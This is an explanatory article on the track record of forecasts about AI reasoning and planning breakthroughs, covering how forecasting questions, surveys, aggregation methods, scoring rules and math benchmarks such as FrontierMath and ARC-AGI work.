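# Forecasting breakthroughs in AI reasoning and planning: the track record, and how a breakthrough is identified

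## What is forecast, and what counts as a breakthrough

Forecasts of AI reasoning and planning are predictions about how well AI systems will handle problems that take many steps, such as proving a theorem, writing a working program or organising a project. Since 2021, AI researchers, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public have assigned probabilities to such predictions in surveys, in tournaments and on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as a probability. The dates for many of these forecasts have now passed. Checking them is hard, partly because people use the word "breakthrough" for several kinds of event, and an achievement can be a breakthrough of one kind but not another.

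### Reasoning models and test-time compute

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time, each based on all the text before it. The early chatbots started answering at once, however hard the question. They used more energy on longer answers, but they had not learned to do extra work when a question called for it. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge exaggerates a little when it says that ChatGPT would use about as much energy on two plus two as on the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unsolved.

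A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The written-out steps are called a "chain of thought". OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced a model called o1, reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time spent on each question.

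Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation developers use to train it. OpenAI's own figures for o1 show that using more of it can raise scores. On the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The underlying model was the same throughout, but the two higher scores used more computation per answer, and the highest also relied on the scoring function.

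A reasoning model's score depends on how much reasoning it is allowed, so a forecast of what AI will be able to do is incomplete unless it specifies that amount. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query. Proving even a trivial fact might take a few thousand, and all 32,768 were not enough for a typical problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world contest for high-school students.

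### Reasoning and planning

Reasoning means reaching a correct conclusion through steps, and planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal under constraints. A proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example of reasoning. A reader can check it line by line, and nothing in the world changes between steps. Arranging a wedding is an example of planning. The couple must book the hall before they send the invitations and pay the band and the caterer from the same budget, and one early mistake can ruin every later step. Checking a plan requires carrying it out or simulating it to see whether it reaches the goal without breaking a constraint.

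Reasoning and planning overlap. A planner has to reason about what each action will do, and anyone working on a long proof has to decide which approach to try next. But skill at one may not carry over to the other. In November 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI raised the possibility that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The newsletter did not present this as a finding, but the possibility is a good reason to treat a forecast about olympiad problems as a forecast about reasoning and only indirectly about planning.

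### What makes a forecast checkable

OpenAI ended its o1 announcement by saying it believed this line of models would "unlock many new use cases" in the sciences, programming and mathematics. This prediction is very likely true, but it can't be scored. It doesn't specify a date or how many new uses to expect, and two honest readers could disagree about whether a given use was new or whether o1 had unlocked it. It also doesn't include a probability, so readers can't tell how confident OpenAI was.

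Compare a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* (the 2025 contest). It has all four parts of a checkable forecast:

- a quantity: a score high enough for a gold medal on the 2025 problems
- a date: reliable publications must report the result within a month of the contest
- a probability: while the contest was still ahead, traders put it at 77%
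- resolution criteria, the written rule that settles how the question came out: the AI works under the same time limits as the human contestants, it may use ordinary language or formal notation, and anything short of this counts as a "no"

A forecaster can also give a range instead of a single probability, which suits questions that begin with "when". On the forecasting site Metaculus, 286 people contributed to *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (Metaculus, 2021), also about the IMO. At one point their combined forecast had a median of 12 June 2026, with a quarter of the probability before 14 March 2025 and a quarter after 27 June 2028. They gave 0.7% to dates beyond 2099. Once such a question resolves, the forecast can be compared with the actual date. A related question about the programming olympiad, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022), resolved to 3 February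 2025, while the community's forecast was 28 November 2025.

The Metaculus question about IMO gold requires the AI to be open-source. It therefore did not resolve in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores from experimental models that outsiders could not download. Someone who had read only the question's short form, "AI wins IMO gold", would have thought it was settled.

When targets are looser, wording can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the targets, since full automation also requires businesses to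 put the machines to work. But framing the question differently, with the definition unchanged, also moved estimates by ten to 15 years. Better definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

They recommend that governments tie their plans to observable triggers, such as the point at which AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. This is a much better trigger than "advanced AI", but a forecasting question would also need to specify which projects count, the required success rate, the deadline, and who decides the outcome.

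### Four senses of "breakthrough"

A *threshold crossing* happens when a system reaches a level that somebody named in advance, such as a gold-medal score. Establishing one requires only the rule and the result. A *trend break* happens when measured progress departs from its earlier rate by more than noise explains, so identifying one requires a series of earlier measurements. A *new method* is a technique that makes possible what earlier techniques did not. Establishing one requires some account of the technique and a comparison with systems that lack it. A *landmark result* is a single achievement that experts in the field regard as important, such as the proof of a famous conjecture, so the evidence for one is the experts' judgment.

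The 2025 IMO shows how much these can differ. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, split across two sessions of four and a half hours. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that 72 of the 630 human contestants won gold that year. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold.

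The 35-point score met the main terms of the Manifold question but fell short of the *IMO Grand Challenge*, an earlier proposal that also set a gold medal as the target but had stricter rules. The AI had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and its developers had to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for users of the language, one participant said Google DeepMind's result failed two of the four criteria: "no lean, no reproducability". Another replied that nobody had ever made the rules official and that the organisers could relax them.

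The research group Epoch AI thought the contest could hardly have revealed a trend break. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and an older Google system, AlphaProof, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A modest but real jump would have shown up on problems rated between 25 and 50, and the 2025 contest had none. Epoch AI therefore called the gold an incremental step, mainly in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in the five they solved. Its argument is that the evidence was thin, so the models may still have jumped in ability. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had already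 separated results that might generate hype from results that would be informative.

Both companies claimed new methods. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", but the company did not share the technical details, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* noted. Google disclosed somewhat more. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a model that explores several lines of solution in parallel and was trained with new reinforcement learning on multi-step problems. For Google's silver-medal entry in 2024, human experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language and finished within the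 contest's time limit.

It is unclear whether gold required anything new in the training. Huang and Yang put three publicly available models in a loop. The model drafts a solution and revises it, then, under a different prompt, grades the result strictly and lists the errors. It corrects them and grades again, and the loop accepts a solution only if it passes five out of five checks. Each of the three models solved five of the six problems this way. An outside evaluation that picked the best of 32 attempts, without the loop, had found accuracies of 21% to 38%. Epoch AI cautioned that nobody had registered in advance or independently verified an early claim of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the result holds, the companies' undisclosed training was not necessary for a gold medal. The loop is itself a method, though, and largely an organized way to use test-time compute.

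Whether the 2025 IMO gold medal counts as a landmark depends on who is judging. Google DeepMind (2024) described the IMO as a widely recognised "grand challenge in machine learning", and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the 2025 score a "much-desired milestone". Research mathematicians judge importance differently. On Lean Zulip (2024), Kevin Buzzard responded to the 2024 silver medal by calling the contest "child's play compared to research mathematics", where an advance can take a person months or years. His objection is to the contest itself, so it also applies to the gold medal.

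A forecaster who in January 2025 predicted "a breakthrough in AI mathematics" for that year could therefore claim to have been right, and a critic could call the forecast wrong, even if both accepted the same facts about the contest.

### The events behind the record

Much of the record turns on a few events. The dates for May to October 2026 follow Understanding AI.

- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases an early version of o1, its first reasoning model.
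- July 2025: experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores at the IMO.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that a language model has resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known open problem in geometry.
- September 2026: OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.
- October 2026: OpenAI releases more than 700 mathematical results at once.
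- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic releases a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he developed with the company's model Claude; the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later.

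## How forecasts are collected and scored

Most forecasts of these events came from surveys and contests. The organizers wrote a question, chose people to answer it, collected a number from each, combined the numbers and later scored the result. Choices at each step affect the headline figure, and a few have shifted it by decades.

### Writing the question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. In one question, panellists forecast the highest score an AI model will have reached on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full resolution criteria, which mostly deal with things that could go wrong. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, normally supplies the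 score. If Epoch AI changes the existing problems, the institute will pay for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score for a year, perhaps because models have passed 90% and developers have lost interest, at least three experts from outside the panel will help settle the answer. If a model did well because its training data contained the problems, the institute may adjust or disqualify the score.

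Simpler rules can leave a question without an answer. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, runs a yearly forecasting survey. One question for 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, OpenAI removed the category in April, so the question could not be resolved. Recorded outcomes can also change later. In the same analysis, Epoch AI first reported 66.3% as the year's best result on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and later 72.6%, which changed every forecaster's error on that question.

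Even with good rules, people can misread what they are forecasting. LEAP's organisers discarded a question about AI in schools because panelists had understood it in opposite ways. The panel's first report contained a subtler confusion. The organisers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain of moderate progress could also have answered 23% if they expected a minority of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded the finding after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

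The largest known effect of wording comes from the surveys of published AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run since 2016. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The even-odds dates, mentioned earlier, were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 round, put the even-odds date 45 years away for all tasks and 122 years away for all occupations. In the latest round, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 for tasks and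 2098 for occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

Both versions of the question told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither included the deployment requirement that Sarma and colleagues mention. Grace and colleagues list respondents missing this instruction among several possible causes of the gap. Respondents who got the occupations question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, and until it is explained, neither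 date deserves much weight on its own.

Surveys use the abbreviation HLMI for different targets. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it meant machines that together outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In AI Impacts surveys, it means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If a chart combined the two sets of forecasts, part of any apparent change in opinion would come from the difference in definitions.

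### Choosing who answers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers from two conferences, and 352 responded. In 2023 it reached 18,459 working email addresses for researchers from six venues, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In a small pilot, researchers offered $50 had responded at a much higher rate than those offered nothing, so the organisers offered everyone $50. They also kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be especially likely to take part.

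For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. This matters because those researchers see new models before anyone else does. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that publishing papers is not evidence of forecasting skill.

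Other projects rely on skilled forecasters. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consisted of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consisted of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and the other two benchmarks tested the recognition of images and video. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of it for the later years. The record MATH score for the first year appeared on the day the question resolved, so a deadline one day earlier would have excluded it.

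Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Members can update their forecasts while a question is open, and on ordinary questions they compete for points instead of money. They choose which questions to answer, so each question's crowd forecast comes from a different group of people who found that question interesting.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these subjects. Others were superforecasters, most of whom had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Participants worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with another team's written arguments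 to consult. The institute rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. The later forecasts contain more shared information than a survey can collect, but they are no longer independent, so a persuasive team member who is wrong can pull several forecasts in the same direction.

LEAP seeks forecasts from experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the experts first invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited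 but only 8% of respondents. The organisers gave less weight to the first group's answers and more to the second's to better match the invited group, but this hardly changed the results. Reweighting can correct only for recorded traits, and people who agree to a monthly survey may differ in other ways from those who decline.

By contrast, the AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open to anyone. It had 421 respondents, most of whom found it through the organisation's posts on X or its newsletter. Of these respondents, 73% reported some experience in AI, and most of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. At about the same time, the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the same milestone at 2042. The two surveys calculated their midpoints differently, but much of the 12-year difference probably comes from the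 AI Digest recruiting mostly from its own audience.

### Eliciting a number

AI Impacts puts each question about dates in one of two forms. Half the respondents are given fixed periods of 10, 20 and 50 years and estimate how likely the milestone is within each. The other half are given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. A person with a settled view would give consistent answers to both forms. In 2023, the group given fixed years put a 50% chance of "all tasks" 34 years away, while a similar group given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Earlier rounds had shown an effect in the same direction. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight in its published date of 2047.

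Another comparison comes from a LEAP survey in April and May 2026, which asked experts about the time horizon measured by the research group METR. This is the length of software task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a baseline of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but did not give a model even odds of reaching eight hours until 2030. These answers imply a little over one doubling in eight months, then about one more in the following three or four years. The two medians may reflect different experts, and some may have expected a sharp slowdown. It seems more likely that people think differently when asked how long the horizon will be by a given date than when asked when it will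 reach a given length.

For quantities such as benchmark scores, LEAP collects each forecaster's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile, an even chance of falling below the 50th (the median), and a one-in-four chance of exceeding the 75th. A forecaster who enters 40%, 60% and 80% for a benchmark therefore thinks the score has an even chance of landing between 40% and 80%.

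Forecasting software can limit how much uncertainty participants can express. Hypermind capped the width of forecasts on some questions, so participants who wanted to allow for a very high score sometimes could not. Metaculus lets forecasters combine several curves, so they can express that slow progress is likely but a sudden leap is possible. When a result falls far outside a crowd's range, the software's limits may be part of the reason.

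The starting figure that organisers supply may also affect forecasts. The AI Digest first gave respondents a best score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It updated the reference figures several weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 model had reached 71.7%, so early and late respondents were in effect extrapolating from different scores. LEAP also supplies past data, along with charts on which panelists can drag their forecasts up and down.

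Pay and the time forecasters spend differ considerably between projects. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. AI Impacts pays only for participation, and it would have trouble rewarding accuracy because most of its questions concern distant or loosely specified events.

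Analysts then have to clean the raw answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 196 people gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one. Those answers are contradictory, so the analysts removed them. They also changed "2033" to "10" where someone had typed a date instead of a number of years, and entered "never" as 100 million years. LEAP's analysts raised any forecast for the best FrontierMath score that was below 19%, because a model had already scored 19%.

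### Combining the answers

AI Impacts collects three points from each respondent and uses them to build the curve it publishes. For example, a researcher might give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts fit a gamma distribution (a curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right) as closely as possible to these three points. The fit is usually inexact because the distribution has only two adjustable numbers. By using it, the analysts also assume that the milestone will arrive eventually. For every future year, they then average all the respondents' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived by that year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

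Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and aggregating them both involve judgment. Small technical choices affect the results. AI Impacts first reported 2059 as its date from the 2022 survey, then 2060 after changes to the code and data cleaning.

The simplest ways to combine forecasts of a single probability are to take the mean or the median. A third method, log-odds pooling, converts each probability *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages these and converts the average back to a probability. If five forecasters put the chance of some result at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their log-odds are −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −2.20 and 0.41. The average is −2.64, or a probability of 6.6%. The table compares the three methods for this group and for two groups in which one person holds a more extreme view.

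| Individual forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 95% | 22.6% | 5% | 10.6% |

The median ignores both changes. The mean responds to the enthusiast but barely changes when the other person goes from 1% to 0.01%. On the log-odds scale, that drop is as large as a move from 50% to 99%, so it cuts a forecast pooled on that scale by more than half. This is sensible if the person has strong evidence, but carelessness with the zeros would have the same effect. Murphy and colleagues note that the plain median does well in many settings, and in the XPT the median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual.

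LEAP also publishes pooled distributions for quantities. Its analysts fit a curve to each panelist's three percentiles, then mix the curves. The result is what someone would get by picking a panelist at random, with the survey weights, and drawing an outcome from that person's curve. The variance of the mixture has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecaster's curve + variance between the forecasters' means

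Across the questions in the first three surveys, 49% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A published range may reflect only the disagreement or both. For the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians, which shows only how much their best guesses differed, ran from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which also includes each expert's own uncertainty, ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles, the curves depend on an assumed shape, so a pooled distribution is a poor guide to what panelists think about extreme outcomes.

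Murphy and colleagues add that mixing is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can itself be miscalibrated. If two people with separate pieces of evidence each reasonably arrive at 80%, someone with both pieces would usually be more confident, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

### Scoring a forecast

After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

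- **Brier score:** (*p* − *o*)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.
- **Logarithmic score:** ln *p* if the event happened, and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. Zero is perfect, and there is no limit to how negative the score can be.
- **Quantile loss, or pinball loss:** for a forecast *x* of the quantile *q* and an outcome *y*, the loss is *q*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is at or above *x*, and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) if it is below. Lower is better.

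LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and the quantile loss for ranges. Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score. All three rules are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is *b* and reports *p* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which equals *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)². The first term does not depend on *p*, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *b*. But if only the top few forecasters win money, an extreme forecast that will probably fail may give a better chance of a prize than an honest one.

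In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win IMO gold by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* An AI system did so in July 2025. The table shows the scores for both groups and for a forecast of 50%, along with the scores each would have received if none had won gold by the deadline.

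| Forecast | Brier, gold | Brier, no gold | Log score, gold | Log score, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| A coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Both groups did very badly on the Brier score, though the experts did slightly better. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly. The experts had given the outcome about 3.7 times as much probability, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the 1.32 gap between their scores. The two rules differ most when the forecast probability of the actual outcome is near zero. Someone who had given gold a probability of zero would have received a Brier score of 1, not much worse than the superforecasters' 0.955, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

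Ranges are scored similarly. Suppose one forecaster gives 40%, 60% and 80% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a benchmark score, and a more confident one gives 55%, 60% and 65%. If the score is 62%, the losses at the three percentiles add up to 11 percentage points for the first forecaster and 3.5 for the second. If the score is 90%, the totals are 35 and 42.5. Lower totals are better, so the narrower range does better when the outcome is close to it and worse when the outcome is far away.

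### From scores to a track record

A bad average score can come from bias, poor calibration or a lack of sharpness. *Bias* means that errors tend to go in one direction, for example if forecasts of AI progress are usually too low. *Calibration* means that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the events given a 20% chance happen. *Sharpness* is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, or how narrow the forecast ranges are.

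If 10 of 100 possible events happen, a forecaster who gives each a 10% chance has no bias, perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.09. But these forecasts don't indicate which 10 events to expect. A second forecaster gives 50% to 20 events, including all 10 that happen, and 0% to the other 80. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but much sharper, and scores 0.05. A third gives 0% to half the events and 20% to the rest, and five events happen in each half. The average forecast is right, so there is no overall bias, but both probabilities are wrong and the score is 0.10. Sharpness is useful only alongside calibration. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters were sharper than the experts, and this worsened their scores.

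A single question cannot establish any of this. Suppose the real chance of olympiad gold by 2025, given everything knowable in 2022, was 5%. The superforecasters' 2.3% would then have been closer to the truth than the experts' 8.6%, and the superforecasters would have scored better 19 times out of 20. But the question resolved only once, and the ranking depends entirely on the outcome, as the "no gold" columns show. Luck of this kind averages out only over many questions.

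The outcomes of questions about AI tend to move together, so a forecaster's average score on several of them may be less informative than the number of questions suggests. An advance such as reasoning models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science at once, and a forecaster who underestimated it will be wrong on all of them. Epoch AI observes that results on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. If every pair among *n* questions has correlation *r*, the average score is about as informative as one from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an assumption here, four questions provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and 20 provide as much as 1.9, so adding more benchmarks hardly helps. Adding questions on other subjects, as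 the XPT did, better measures who forecasts well in general but reveals less about who understands AI.

Scores also mean little without something to compare them with. A forecaster who gives 1% to a hundred disasters that don't occur will have an excellent Brier score, possibly without knowing anything about the subject. The usual comparison is with two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the recent trend will continue. On the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, individual participants beat neither rule on average, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

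Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 40% last year, a forecaster predicts 55% for this year, and the result is 65%. The forecaster's error is 10 percentage points. A no-change forecast of 40% misses by 25 points, so expecting progress made the forecast more accurate. But extending last year's gain in a straight line gives 60%, which misses by only 5 points, so the forecaster did worse than simple extrapolation.

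If the trend rule's straight line is continued for three more years, it reaches an impossible 120%. Extending the trend in log-odds instead gives 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over the four years. These forecasts stay below 100%, but a real benchmark may not follow that curve either.

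## How benchmarks measure reasoning

A forecaster can correctly predict that a benchmark score will reach 64% and still know little about how well the model reasons, because the score also depends on who wrote the questions, what the answer key contains and what the testers let the model use.

In 2021, OpenAI tested a model on math word problems for schoolchildren from a set now known as GSM8K. The model scored 55% and a group of nine- to 12-year-olds scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Mark Chen, now the company's chief research officer, remembers jumping up and down at results of this kind. By 2023 the test was easy for OpenAI's best model, and benchmark designers had to write harder questions.

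### What goes into a score

FrontierMath is meant to measure advanced mathematical reasoning, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains how the test works. Expert mathematicians write original problems, nearly all of which stay unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has an answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a program can compare with the author's. The software that runs the test, called the harness, lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. The model can use up to a million tokens but must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

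OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. This is evidence that Astra can usually find the final answer to a very hard problem when an expert already knows the answer and a program can check it. It is much weaker evidence that Astra could prove the answer or choose a problem worth solving.

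### Benchmarks with different designs

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH in 2021. It consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. A program checks only the final answer. The researchers published the problems with full solutions, so anyone training a model could include them in the training data, deliberately or not.

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has not met before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses harder rules, often several at once. Its designers tried the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The average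 participant solved about 60%, so the human baseline can be given as 100% for the panel or 60% for one person. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games and also tests planning.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The organisers tested each submitted question on leading models and discarded those the models could answer. This filter explains part of the low launch score, since even capable models will score low on questions chosen because those models fail them. Some of the early improvement may come from newer models failing on different questions.

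| Benchmark | Best score at or near launch | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% (2021) | about 98% (2025, on a 500-problem sample) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% (January 2025) | 57% without tools, 65% with tools (April 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | under 2% (November 2024) | 87% (June 2026, corrected version) |
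| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 100% (September 2026, corrected version) |

The ARC-AGI-1 launch figure is for a language model. Specialised puzzle-solving programs reached about 20% in a 2020 contest. Anthropic itself reported the April 2026 figures on Humanity's Last Exam for its Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models have probably exceeded those figures and the ARC-AGI-2 figure.

### FrontierMath, from launch to saturation

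Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark on 7 November 2024 because models were scoring too high on GSM8K and MATH for those tests to distinguish between them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. The original 300 problems were divided into three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems to exploratory questions that an early doctoral student might work on. Leading models solved fewer than 2%. Fields medalist Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain too hard for models for several years. This history comes from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

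Many contributors to the FrontierMath benchmark did not know that OpenAI was funding it. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI did not at first explain that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions. It promised to set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. An Epoch AI comment quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a "verbal agreement" that the material would not be used for training, and one reader replied that Epoch AI should get the agreement in writing.

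Tier 4 followed in July 2025, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor spent up to several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. At launch, models had solved only three of the problems across all attempts, and those solutions relied on correct but unjustified assumptions. Epoch AI suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. By January 2026, the record had risen from Gemini 3 Pro's 19% to GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

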